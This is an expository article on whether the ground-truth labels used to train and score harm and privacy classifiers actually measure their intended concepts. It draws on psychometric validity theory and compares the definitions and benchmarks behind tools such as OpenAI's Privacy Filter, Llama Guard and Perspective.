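# Construct validity of ground-truth labels for harm and privacy classifiers

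## How labels are made and what it means for them to be valid

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. Online platforms and AI companies use classifiers to find harmful text, such as hate speech or encouragement to self-harm, and private information, such as a person's name next to a phone number. Developers train most of these classifiers on examples that already have labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". They hold back some of the labeled examples from training, run the finished classifier on them and count how often its answers match the labels. A label treated as correct in training and scoring is called a ground-truth label.

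Human annotators or language models, called labeling models, assign these labels. Both follow a rubric, a written specification of what each label covers. The construct, a term from psychological testing, is the concept that a label should measure, such as hate speech or loss of privacy.

Despite its name, a ground-truth label is a stand-in for the true value, which may be unknown or disputed. For some concepts, a single true value may not exist at all. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that nobody would need annotators if the true value were available for every item. The stand-in may be a "gold label", which often comes from an expert, or a "silver label", which is typically the majority answer of several annotators. It is reasonable to ask whether any such label measures the concept it is named after. Scoring a classifier against the labels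 can't answer this, because a classifier that perfectly reproduces faulty labels gets a perfect score.

### A harm label, from concept to training data

*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes how labels were made for a family of classifiers that screen Polish text for chatbots. The developers started with the concept of unsafe text and divided it into five categories: self-harm, hate, sex, vulgarity and crime. Annotators chose the categories that applied to each text, and the developers recorded the percentage of annotators who chose each category.

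In training, the classifier learns to reproduce that percentage (a "soft label"), so a text that half the annotators called hateful has a target of 0.5. Scoring requires a yes or a no, so the developers count a text as hateful if at least 60 percent of annotators called it hateful. By this rule, the dataset of roughly 6,900 texts contains 3,781 safe texts, 988 hateful, 895 sexual, 796 about self-harm, 411 vulgar and 311 about crime. These figures add up to more than the total because a text can belong to several categories.

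The classifier's output becomes a yes at 0.5, which does not match the cut-off used for the labels. As a result, a classifier that reproduced the annotators' percentages exactly would answer yes to a text with 55 percent support, and the evaluation would count that answer as an error.

Researchers make choices that shape labels before annotation begins. One of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had to prepare websites' terms of service so that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, could rate how clear they were. Removing the web formatting could lose bold type and font size, which affect clarity, but leaving the code in could make the text hard to read. The ratings would partly reflect whichever option the researcher chose. Published accounts of annotation rarely discuss such choices.

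Language models now do much of the labeling that human annotators used to do. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes GuardZoo, which pools material from nine existing safety datasets. Those datasets used different names for similar violations, so the compilers drew up a common list of 15 unsafe categories and relabeled everything. Three commercial language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) independently judged whether each item was safe and named the categories that unsafe items violated. Human experts then settled the 12,327 items that remained in dispute. This method saves a great deal of human reading and reserves the experts for contested cases, but they never see an item that all three models misread in the same way, because it causes no dispute.

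### A privacy label, from concept to training data

A privacy label often attaches to a stretch of text, called a span, instead of a whole message. The model card, or technical description, of Privacy Filter describes how OpenAI produced such labels (OpenAI, 2026). Privacy Filter is a small model that finds and masks personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. The rubric reduces private information to eight categories, each defined in about one line. Six have "private" in their names and cover people, dates, phone numbers, web links, postal addresses and email addresses. The other two cover account numbers and secrets, meaning passwords and similar credentials. "Private person" covers the name of a private person, including usernames that identify someone specific. "Private date" covers a date of birth, a birth year or another date that identifies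 a private person.

The training labels came from several sources. Some public data was already labeled. Where labels were missing, OpenAI had a GPT-5 family model annotate the text in four configurations, which combined two output formats with two levels of reasoning effort. For synthetic examples, OpenAI inserted known identifiers into natural-sounding text, so the labels were known in advance, and automated checks removed examples in which the identifier was missing or an extra one appeared. The classifier assigns each token (a word or part of a word) to one of 33 classes. Each category has four classes, which mark the beginning, middle or end of a span or a single-token span, and one further class marks tokens that contain nothing private.

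The labels for scoring had a different origin. One test set, PII-Masking-300k, is a synthetic multilingual benchmark with its own, finer categories, which OpenAI converted into its eight. Twelve kinds of number, including passport numbers, tax numbers, credit cards and cryptocurrency addresses, became "account number". Dates of birth, card expiry dates and plain dates all became "private date". OpenAI dropped categories that had no counterpart. The ground truth in this test therefore depends on the benchmark's rubric, OpenAI's rubric and the conversion between them.

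### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators compare the classifier's answers with the labels and sort them into counts. A true positive (TP) is an item that the classifier flags and that the label marks as positive. A false positive (FP) is one that the classifier flags against the label. A false negative (FN) is one that the label marks and the classifier misses. Three scores follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

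Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are labeled positive. Recall is the share of items labeled positive that the classifier flags. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high. Evaluators prefer these scores to the percentage of correct answers because harmful items are usually rare. In the Polish dataset, where 4.5 percent of texts concern crime, a classifier that never flagged crime would be right more than 95 percent of the time, but its recall would be zero.

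In its announcement of Privacy Filter, OpenAI reports a precision of 94.04 percent and a recall of 98.04 percent on PII-Masking-300k, which give an F1 of 96 percent. OpenAI also found and corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. Against the corrected labels, the same classifier had a precision of 96.79 percent, a recall of 98.08 percent and an F1 of 97.43 percent. The share of its flagged spans that counted as mistakes fell from about 6 percent to about 3 percent, so a good part of the apparent over-masking came from errors in the labels.

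### Disputes about meaning and disputes about procedure

People can reject a score like this for quite different reasons. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, adapt a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that helps to keep those reasons apart. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole loose collection of meanings that people attach to a term.
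- The systematized concept is one explicit definition that somebody has picked out of that collection, with an account of how the concept shows itself in things an observer can see.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that put the definition to work, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and rules for combining answers.
- The measurements are the labels or numbers that result.

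Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. At first, the phrase covers every group and every sense of "demean". A team might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and choose a definition that includes dehumanizing associations and threats to people's sense of dignity. This definition is still too loose to use for counting. Research in sociolinguistics and social psychology supplies patterns that an observer can recognize, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The team gives the concept a definite meaning by deciding to count the occurrences of each pattern and add up the counts.

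The practical questions come only after that. Sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers could do the counting. Crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Whoever does it needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the team needs pilot studies to find where the guidelines are unclear.

A dispute over the resulting numbers can be about meaning or about procedure, and Wallach and colleagues discuss an example of each. In the first, a reader with a disability objects that the list omits a familiar pattern, the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Better training for the annotators would not resolve this dispute, because they followed the definition that the reader rejects. In the second, an auditor finds a programming error that drops one pattern's count from the total, which the team can fix without reopening the definition. If no written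 definition links the term to the instrument, the two complaints look alike, since in each case someone thinks the numbers are wrong. People outside the technical team also lose their best way to take part in the dispute, because a policymaker or a member of an affected group can read and contest a definition far more easily than an annotation pipeline.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give a general description of a stereotype and then leave crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a factually true generalization about a group counts.

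Some steps that look like data cleaning also affect what a label means. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occurred together. But a landlord's polite notice that excludes tenants of one religion discriminates without expressing hatred, and after the merger it falls in the same category as a racist tirade.

It is harder to say whether the 60 percent rule in *Bielik Guard* belongs to the definition or the measurement. *Bielik Guard* treats safety as a matter of social consensus, which it distinguishes from objective truth. If hateful text is text that most people in a community would call hateful, the share of votes is part of the definition, and changing the threshold from 60 to 50 percent changes what "hateful" means. If hatefulness lies in what a text expresses about its target, the vote is only a way to measure it, and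 the threshold can be tuned. Teams also don't always work through the levels in order. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that teams often go back and revise their definition because of cost and feasibility. That is defensible as long as the team writes down the revised definition, because otherwise a budget decision changes what the label means and nobody outside the team can tell.

### What validity means

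Psychologists met the same difficulty with personality tests. They usually checked a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester cared about. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when no criterion deserves that much trust. They imagined a test that treats counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's rating of the same trait as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, even though he was easygoing in conversation. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be just as good or as poor a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. The rating is the criterion only because the study was designed that way.

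A ground-truth label plays the same role as the psychiatrist's rating. A precision of 94 percent measures how well a classifier agrees with the labels, but not how well the labels agree with the concept.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed gathering many kinds of evidence about a construct instead of searching for one ultimate standard, a process they called construct validation. In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an exam. This result fits a test of proneness to anxiety, but also a test of academic ambition. Correlations of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness favor anxiety, while negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims make ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is enough to show what the test measures, and the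 negligible correlations are as important as the substantial ones.

They also allowed that a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to check it. The idea of temperature began with the sense of touch, and the expansion of mercury first drew interest because it tracked felt warmth. The thermometer later replaced touch because observers agreed on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and a theory of heat explained the connection. A labeling model might similarly come to deserve more trust than the annotators whose labels were first used to check it. But agreement with those annotators could not establish this, and hate speech has no obvious counterpart to a melting point.

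*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself, because scores also depend on who responds and in what setting. Messick used "score" for any coding or summary of observed regularities, including qualitative ones, so the theory also covers labels. The main American associations for psychology, education research and educational measurement take the same position in their joint testing standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Each further use needs its own support, and the standards reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

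OpenAI presents Privacy Filter as one of several safeguards for reducing the personal data in logs, documents and training sets, and warns against treating its output as a guarantee of anonymity. Its labels can be taken to mean that a marked span is probably an identifier, or that a text without marked spans exposes nobody. Evidence for the first interpretation does little to support the second. Similarly, a hate label may work well for choosing comments for a moderator to read but badly as grounds for closing accounts. Under the joint standards, anyone who puts scores to a use the developer did not support has to supply the evidence for that use.

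Messick also counted social consequences as part of the evidence. He distinguished harm to a group that occurs because a measure captures the wrong thing, which is a fault in the measure, from harm that follows from an accurate description, which is a problem of social policy. In an example from Wallach and colleagues that could involve either, a system that suppresses demeaning text may also suppress useful answers to members of the targeted groups who ask for advice on writing about their own lives. To tell which kind of problem this is, one has to know whether those answers fit the definition of demeaning text or were labeled demeaning by mistake.

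### Too narrow and too broad

Messick described two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the measure is too broad, and the scores contain "excess reliable variance", meaning systematic differences between scores that come from other constructs or from the method of measurement. Because these differences are systematic, they do not average out when more people label the same text. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so the question is how large they are.

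A rubric for demeaning text that lists only comparisons with animals, objects and diseases underrepresents the concept, because it misses ordinary slurs. In privacy, the sentence "The only dentist in our village is in treatment for alcoholism" contains none of the eight kinds of span that Privacy Filter detects, yet everyone in the village knows who the dentist is. This omission follows from OpenAI's stated policy of training the model to prioritize personal identifiers and often preserve context without a strong link to a person.

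Irrelevant variance enters a harm label when annotators who are supposed to identify demeaning text respond to anger instead. A furious complaint about a late parcel doesn't demean any social group, but it has the same tone as some text that does. Annotators' shortcuts have a similar effect. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed blamed labeling errors on annotators who relied on keywords instead of reading carefully.

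The format of a string can be the irrelevant influence on a privacy label. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample business email whose masked version hides a product's planned launch date, September 18, 2026, as a private date. OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person. A product's launch date identifies nobody, but it looks just like a date of birth. The conversion of the benchmark's categories turned plain dates into private dates, so a classifier would get credit for the same confusion.

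Which influences count as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called the matter tricky and contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the wider construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, swearing is irrelevant to a hate speech label but central to a label for text unsuitable for children. *Bielik Guard* has a separate category for vulgarity, so a swear word that pushes annotators toward "hate" contaminates the hate label.

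### Reliable labels that are not valid

Reliability is the consistency of labels across annotators, across models, or across repeated readings by the same annotator. Labels can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose three annotators read ten comments under a rubric that tells them to mark a comment as hateful if it contains a word from a list of slurs. They could agree on every comment, but their labels would measure the presence of listed slurs rather than hatefulness.

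| Kind of comment | Number | Label under the rubric | Hateful in the intended sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a group that uses a listed slur | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Victim's report of abuse that quotes a listed slur | 2 | Yes | No |
| Attack on a group in ordinary words | 2 | No | Yes |
| Harmless remark | 4 | No | No |

The annotators agree on all ten comments and would agree again a month later. But they identify only two of the four comments that are hateful under the intended concept, and two of their four positive labels are wrong, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. They miss the attacks written in ordinary words, which is construct underrepresentation, and they label victims' reports as hateful, which is construct-irrelevant variance. A classifier that learned the word list would score 1.0 against these labels, and the evaluation would not reveal the problem.

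Efforts to raise agreement among coders can make a label worse. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman's wanting sex. The speakers interrupted one another so often that the coders could not tell whether to count a broken exchange once or three times. The team chose a larger unit of text to increase agreement, but this meant it no longer counted repetitions. The researcher considered this a loss because hearing such a claim five times is likely to affect a listener more than hearing it once.

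Most of the annotation managers in those interviews measured agreement and tried to raise it, even though several acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correct labels. They felt that other people would not accept their data without high agreement. Far fewer researchers check whether an annotator labels the same item the same way over time. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

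Labels still need to be reliable. If the same annotator gives the same comment a different label each week, the label is mostly due to chance, however good the rubric is. Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret, since it can come from carelessness, a vague rubric or an honest difference of opinion.

The joint testing standards cover judges who score other people's work, which is similar to annotation. Under the standards, if judges are supposed to apply particular criteria, people who rely on the scores need evidence that the judges do so and that irrelevant features, such as the handwriting in an essay, do not influence them. The annotators with the word list would pass this check because they applied their criteria faithfully, even though the criteria were flawed. Other labels fail because the labelers do not follow a sound rubric.

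It is difficult to check whether a labeling model's answers come from the rubric in its instructions. The model could instead label by a general notion of hate speech it learned in training, and on easy cases that notion and the rubric would give the same answers. Comparing the four configurations that OpenAI used helps with part of the problem, because it can expose labels that change with the output format, which has nothing to do with whether a phone number is private. But if all four give the same label, the model may have applied the written definition or may have reacted to how the digits look.

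### Validity as existence and cause

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. They present this as simpler than the prevailing theory, which they think dealt with knowledge, meaning and correlation when it should have dealt with existence, reference and causality. On this account, validity is a property of the measure, and gathering evidence as Cronbach, Meehl and Messick described is a way to find out whether the measure has it.

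Under this account, a developer who labels text for harm must name the thing in the world that causes the label. If harm means damage to people, such as the distress or violence that follows a post, then it certainly exists. But it comes after the post, often to people the annotator never meets, and an event that has not yet happened cannot cause a label. At best, the text tends to cause damage and the annotator detects that tendency. Someone would then have to show that the tendency exists and that it is a single attribute rather than a different one for hate, self-harm and crime.

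Other readings of harm meet the two conditions more easily but cover less. If harm means a feature of the content, such as a comparison between a group and vermin, then the feature is in the text and reading it causes the label, but this concept is much narrower than the word "harm" suggests. If harm means what a community judges to be harmful, which is close to the position of *Bielik Guard*, then the judgments exist and cause the votes. These labels can be valid for the judgments of the people who voted, but anyone who cites them as evidence of injury is making a claim about a different attribute.

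The definition from Borsboom and colleagues requires the attribute to exist but sets a low bar for the quality of the label. A hate label that depends mostly on swearing and only slightly on hatefulness would meet its conditions, because variation in hatefulness still causes some variation in the label, even though few people would want to use it. Messick would classify the influence of swearing as irrelevant variance. His approach, however, lets a developer collect favorable correlations for a label without ever saying what the label refers to. Since people disagree about what harm is, data alone will not settle whether the attribute exists, and evidence for a stated interpretation and use is probably the most that a developer can supply. Asking whether variation in the attribute causes variation in the label is still a good test of whether that interpretation is specific enough to be wrong.

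Privacy labels seem partly easier to validate on this account. When a phone number appears in the text, its digits cause the label. But whether the number belongs to a private person or a shop is a fact outside the text, so the labeler must infer it from hints, such as a first name beside the number or opening hours below it. If the hints mislead the labeler, the label will be wrong.

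## How the choice of definition changes harm labels

A rubric's definition of harmful text must specify at least five things: who can be a target, whether the writer's intention or the effect on readers counts, whether to judge a request to a chatbot or the reply, how much of the conversation to read, and how severe the content must be. If the rubric leaves one of these open, annotators have to decide it themselves, and they may decide differently.

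### Five decisions inside a definition

"White men are trash" is hate speech only under definitions that let a historically dominant group be a target. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) uses this example in presenting a method for checking hate speech classifiers against the definitions behind their training data. Definitions also differ in which characteristics they protect. OpenAI's moderation service for developers limits hate to eight characteristics, such as race, religion and caste, and treats hatred of any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. The default definition for Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for screening chatbot conversations, lists eleven characteristics, including serious disease (Meta, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*). Contempt for people with cancer is therefore hate under Meta's definition, but under OpenAI's only if cancer counts as a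 disability.

Some definitions depend on the writer's intention. The definition for Davidson, a widely used 2017 dataset of tweets named after its first author, includes language "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" members of a group. Other definitions depend on the effect on readers. Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google and Jigsaw, describes a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) quotes both definitions and relays an objection to each approach: annotators can't always tell a writer's intention from the text, and the effect varies from reader to reader.

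With chatbots, a labeler can judge what the user asked or what the system answered. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, labels only the answers. It sends a chatbot prompts such as "How do I make a bomb?" and classes each response as violating or non-violating (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). OpenAI scores requests and replies separately. The phrase "how to shoplift" fits its category for advice on illicit acts, although it contains no advice. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so a refusal that counts in a chatbot's favor on AILuminate may still be labeled harmful under OpenAI's categories.

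The amount of context considered can change a message's label. "Do it tonight" is harmless after a question about watering plants but alarming after a conversation about suicide. Llama Guard classifies only the last message but receives the earlier ones as context. AILuminate evaluates one prompt and one response, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this misses hazards that emerge over a longer exchange.

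OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with a separate category for graphic detail. Each category has a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs there. The score is easy to misread as a measure of severity, but a score of 0.9 does not mean worse violence than a score of 0.6.

### Three borderline messages

These decisions matter most for messages near the boundary. The table applies four sets of written definitions to three such messages: a victim's report ("A man on the bus called me a [slur] and told me to go home"), a line of fiction ("'I will burn this village and everyone in it,' the warlord told the elders") and an insult to a politician ("The finance minister is a spineless idiot"). The fourth set comes from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba. The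 classifiers' labels may differ from the ones these definitions imply.

| Message | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | Perspective | XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur | None, unless quoting hate counts as expressing it | None | Profanity, if the slur counts as obscene | None |
| Villain's threat | Violence, if a threat counts as a depiction | None | Threat | Threats and intimidation, if fictional victims count |
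| Insulted minister | Harassment | None | Insult, and probably toxicity | Abusive curses, a type of "hate speech" |

None of the four sets has a rule for quotation. Most of the labels do not apply to the victim's report because their definitions require hatred or an attack, and the person reporting the abuse expresses neither. However, Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, one of those that Fortuna and colleagues examined, uses an older definition under which using a sexist or racial slur is enough to count as hate speech, so the victim's report qualifies.

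Definitions based on what a text shows label the warlord's threat differently from definitions based on what it promotes. OpenAI does not exempt fiction, and its documentation includes a frame from a war movie with a violence score above 0.8. Llama Guard's category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crime, and the warlord's line does none of these. *LLaMA Guard 4*, a page from the research institute QCRI about a test built on the same taxonomy, has "endorse" where Meta has "excuses". A longer story could get a different label because of that one word, since a novel that presents the massacre as understandable revenge might excuse it without endorsing it.

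Labels vary most for the insult to the minister, which counts as hate speech, harassment, an insult or nothing at all, depending on the definition. XGuard classes insulting language against any individual as "hate speech". Llama Guard, by contrast, has no harassment category, its hate category requires a protected characteristic, and its defamation category requires a verifiably false statement.

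AILuminate is missing from the table because it labels only a chatbot's replies. Its twelve hazards include hate and defamation but not harassment. Llama Guard has the same gap, and NVIDIA reports that Meta based its categories on the MLCommons taxonomy. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but datasets and published results that use its definition of toxicity will outlast it.

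### Six datasets compared in 2020

Research datasets had diverged in the same way years earlier. Fortuna and colleagues compared six public English datasets, four from Twitter, one from Facebook and one from Wikipedia comments. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hate speech if it criticized a minority without a well-founded argument or supported a hashtag such as #BanIslam. The definition used for HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women, included references to an ethnic group as a competitor for government resources. A complaint that immigrants get public housing first is hate speech under HatEval's definition, but under Davidson's it counts only if an annotator sees hatred or an intended insult in it.

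Fortuna and colleagues then tested whether categories with the same name contained similar text. They represented each message as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. They then averaged the messages in each category and measured the distances between these averages. Davidson's hate speech category was close to HatEval's but farther from Waseem and Hovy's. "Sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was closer to "toxic" in the Wikipedia dataset than to "misogyny" in a dataset devoted to misogyny. "Toxic" and "aggression" were not close to each other, although two of the datasets used them as umbrella terms for all bad behavior.

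Fortuna and colleagues understood "obscene" and "insult" to be types of toxicity, but in the Wikipedia dataset they found 317 obscene messages and 301 insults without the toxic label.

In a second experiment, they ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on each category together with the harmless messages from the same dataset. Its F1 for hate speech was lower on HatEval than on Davidson, and lower still on the Wikipedia dataset. They concluded that most of the public datasets were incompatible because researchers had used many definitions for equivalent concepts.

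The side-by-side definitions support that conclusion well, but the experiments support it less directly. Averaged word vectors reflect topic and platform as well as meaning, so a category of tweets will differ from a category of Wikipedia comments even if both are labeled using the same definition. F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are. A classifier that catches 80 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.86 if half the messages are harmful, but 0.24 if 1 percent are. Some of the low scores for rare categories, such as threats, would have occurred even if everyone had agreed on what a threat was.

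### What later work found

Dataset builders have not agreed on a definition since then. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that some borrow a definition, some write their own and some supply a list of criteria. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) remarks that very few computer science papers on hate speech state which definition they use. It defines toxic speech as text with vulgar or profane language, which Perspective calls profanity. The insult to the finance minister isn't toxic under that definition because it contains no swearing.

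Khurana and colleagues checked the definitions used in six popular datasets for nine features, such as whether they cover slurs, stereotypes or incitement to violence. In 24 of the 54 cases, the definition did not specify the feature. Two definitions excluded dominant groups as targets, two included them (one only by implication) and two did not address the matter. Only one mentioned incitement to discrimination.

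They then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately clear examples, plus some examples they added. Most classifiers failed on features that their dataset's definition clearly included. One dataset excludes dominant groups as targets, but classifiers trained on it still flagged attacks on white people. In its training data, 746 texts with the word "white" were labeled hateful and 394 were not, and many of those texts expressed white superiority. The classifiers may therefore have learned to associate the word itself with hate. Another dataset includes men as possible targets, but its classifiers missed attacks on men. Its annotators had labeled one text that called men trash as hateful and two others as not hateful.

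Khurana and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on datasets with similar definitions did not generally do better on each other's test sets. This suggests that labels depend at least as much on what the annotators saw and how they read the definition as on the definition itself. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed, because it tested classifiers rather than the labels directly, and a classifier can fail to learn from good labels.

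Developers nevertheless pool datasets to get enough examples. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets in four languages and merges "hate", "offensive" and "abusive" into one positive class where the original datasets labeled them separately. According to the paper, this may inflate apparent recall on datasets with a broader positive class. A classifier gets credit on those datasets for detecting ordinary rudeness, even if it cannot recognize hate.

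Some researchers relabel pooled data under one scheme. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, set aside the original labels on about 120,000 prompts for image generators because the datasets defined them inconsistently. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that when language models relabeled its pooled data, some items switched between safe and unsafe. The developers removed some of these items, which made up about 10 percent of the data. The paper attributes the switches to the different safety standards implicit in its sources, although mistakes by the original annotators or the labeling models could produce the same result.

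### Training under one policy and testing under others

Datasets differ in platform, topic and annotators as well as in definition, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the definition. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the content fixed and changing only the policy. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy in which an image-editing model has altered only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The language model Gemini generated five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. Human annotators then labeled every image under each policy. They labeled no images unsafe under L1 and 59 percent unsafe under L5.

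Piao and colleagues trained a general vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The two training methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching them. The scores below are F1 in percent, except under L1, where the score is accuracy because there are no unsafe images and F1 would be meaningless.

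| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that current guardrails can't generalize from one policy to another. Their most dramatic result, from training on L1, is weak evidence for this. Every correct answer under L1 is "safe", so the model learns to label everything "safe" without using the policy. Supervised training on L5 had milder effects. It raised the score on L5 by 14 points and lowered the score on L1 by about 7, while the scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. The clearest sign of overfitting is the 12-point drop on L5 after training on L4.

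The columns are also hard to compare because the share of unsafe images differs between them. Under L5, a program that called every image unsafe would have a precision of 59 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 of 74. That is higher than the F1 of both the untrained model and the model trained on L5 by reinforcement learning.

QwenGuard-7B, a safety model trained on the policy and data of an earlier project, LlavaGuard, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark but 43.6 on UnsafeBench and 32.8 on SafeEditBench. The competing general model scored 48.7 on SafeEditBench without any safety training. The change in definition may explain some of QwenGuard's drop, but the training method must account for part of it, because a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same data scored 71.8, 62.4 and 45.6 on the same three benchmarks. QwenGuard had also become worse at following instructions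 in general, and returned a safety assessment when asked to count the incoming cars in a picture.

### When different definitions are legitimate

Developers can argue that several definitions are legitimate because classifiers serve different uses. A classifier that enforces Belgian law may have to treat language as a protected characteristic, as Khurana and colleagues point out, but one for another country may not. *YuFeng-XGuard* separates what a text implies from what an operator wants to block, and lets operators add or narrow categories without retraining the model. Meta lets developers rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. The joint testing standards support this argument because they tie validity to a particular interpretation and use.

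The reply answers the validity complaint well if the definition is written down, fits the use, and people interpret the labels accordingly. A newspaper that wants civil comments can label the insult to the finance minister as abuse, and a forum for political argument can label it as acceptable, without either being wrong. The reply fails when a definition works against its own purpose. If a platform adopts the slur criterion to protect minorities and then removes their reports of abuse, being open about the definition doesn't justify the removals.

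Differing definitions become a problem when someone compares two systems. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) accepts that following one dataset's definition is fine, and perhaps desirable, for work on that dataset alone, but notes that conflicting definitions limit which datasets researchers can use together.

In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, 10 attack protected groups, 20 insult individuals and 70 are harmless. A platform that counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech would report a rate of 10 percent, while one that uses XGuard's heading, which also covers insults to individuals, would report 30 percent. If each platform's classifier applied its definition exactly as intended, each would get an F1 of 0.5 when scored against the other platform's labels. The narrow classifier would have a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, and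 the broad classifier would have the reverse.

*YuFeng-XGuard* ranks safety classifiers by average F1 across public benchmarks. A classifier may rank high in such a comparison because it recognizes harm well or because its definition of harm happens to resemble the benchmarks'. Testing every system on the same items under the same written policy removes this ambiguity, but the ranking may not hold under another policy. On SafeEditBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats another general model, GLM-4V-9B, by 70.9 to 68.0 under policy L4 but loses to it by 70.3 to 73.4 under policy L5.

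## Harms that rubrics leave out

Rubrics that disagree about hate speech or harassment can still omit the same harms, such as online bullying. The psychologist Dan Olweus defined schoolyard bullying by three criteria: repetition, an intention to harm and an imbalance of power. Suppose a moderation team wants to detect bullying and lists it as a category, probably under harassment. The team then defines harassment by features an annotator can find in a text, such as insults and threats, and shows the annotator one message at a time.

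The label no longer reflects any of the three criteria for bullying: intent to harm, repetition and an imbalance of power. An annotator can't tell whether "Nobody wants you here" is a joke between friends or the twentieth such message from the most popular pupil in the class. The label therefore records rudeness, which is only part of bullying. This is construct underrepresentation, even though each step that led to it was reasonable on its own.

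*Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020) checked the definitions behind bullying datasets against five criteria: Olweus's three (intent, repetition and power imbalance), plus aggression and visibility among peers. Every available definition lacked at least one of the five, and some researchers had published no definition.

Rubrics leave out knowledge of consequences in the same way. Advice to cut calories may suit one reader and endanger another who has an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three chatbots and had a language model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the model rated the advice at about 5, or "safe". When it also received the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The gap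 did not close when the original question included the facts that users said they would disclose. The study did not validate the model's ratings against human ratings at scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Other harms are omissions, so they have no visible feature. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability harms in language models, includes "erasure", which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant. An annotator looking for offending words will not find any in such text.

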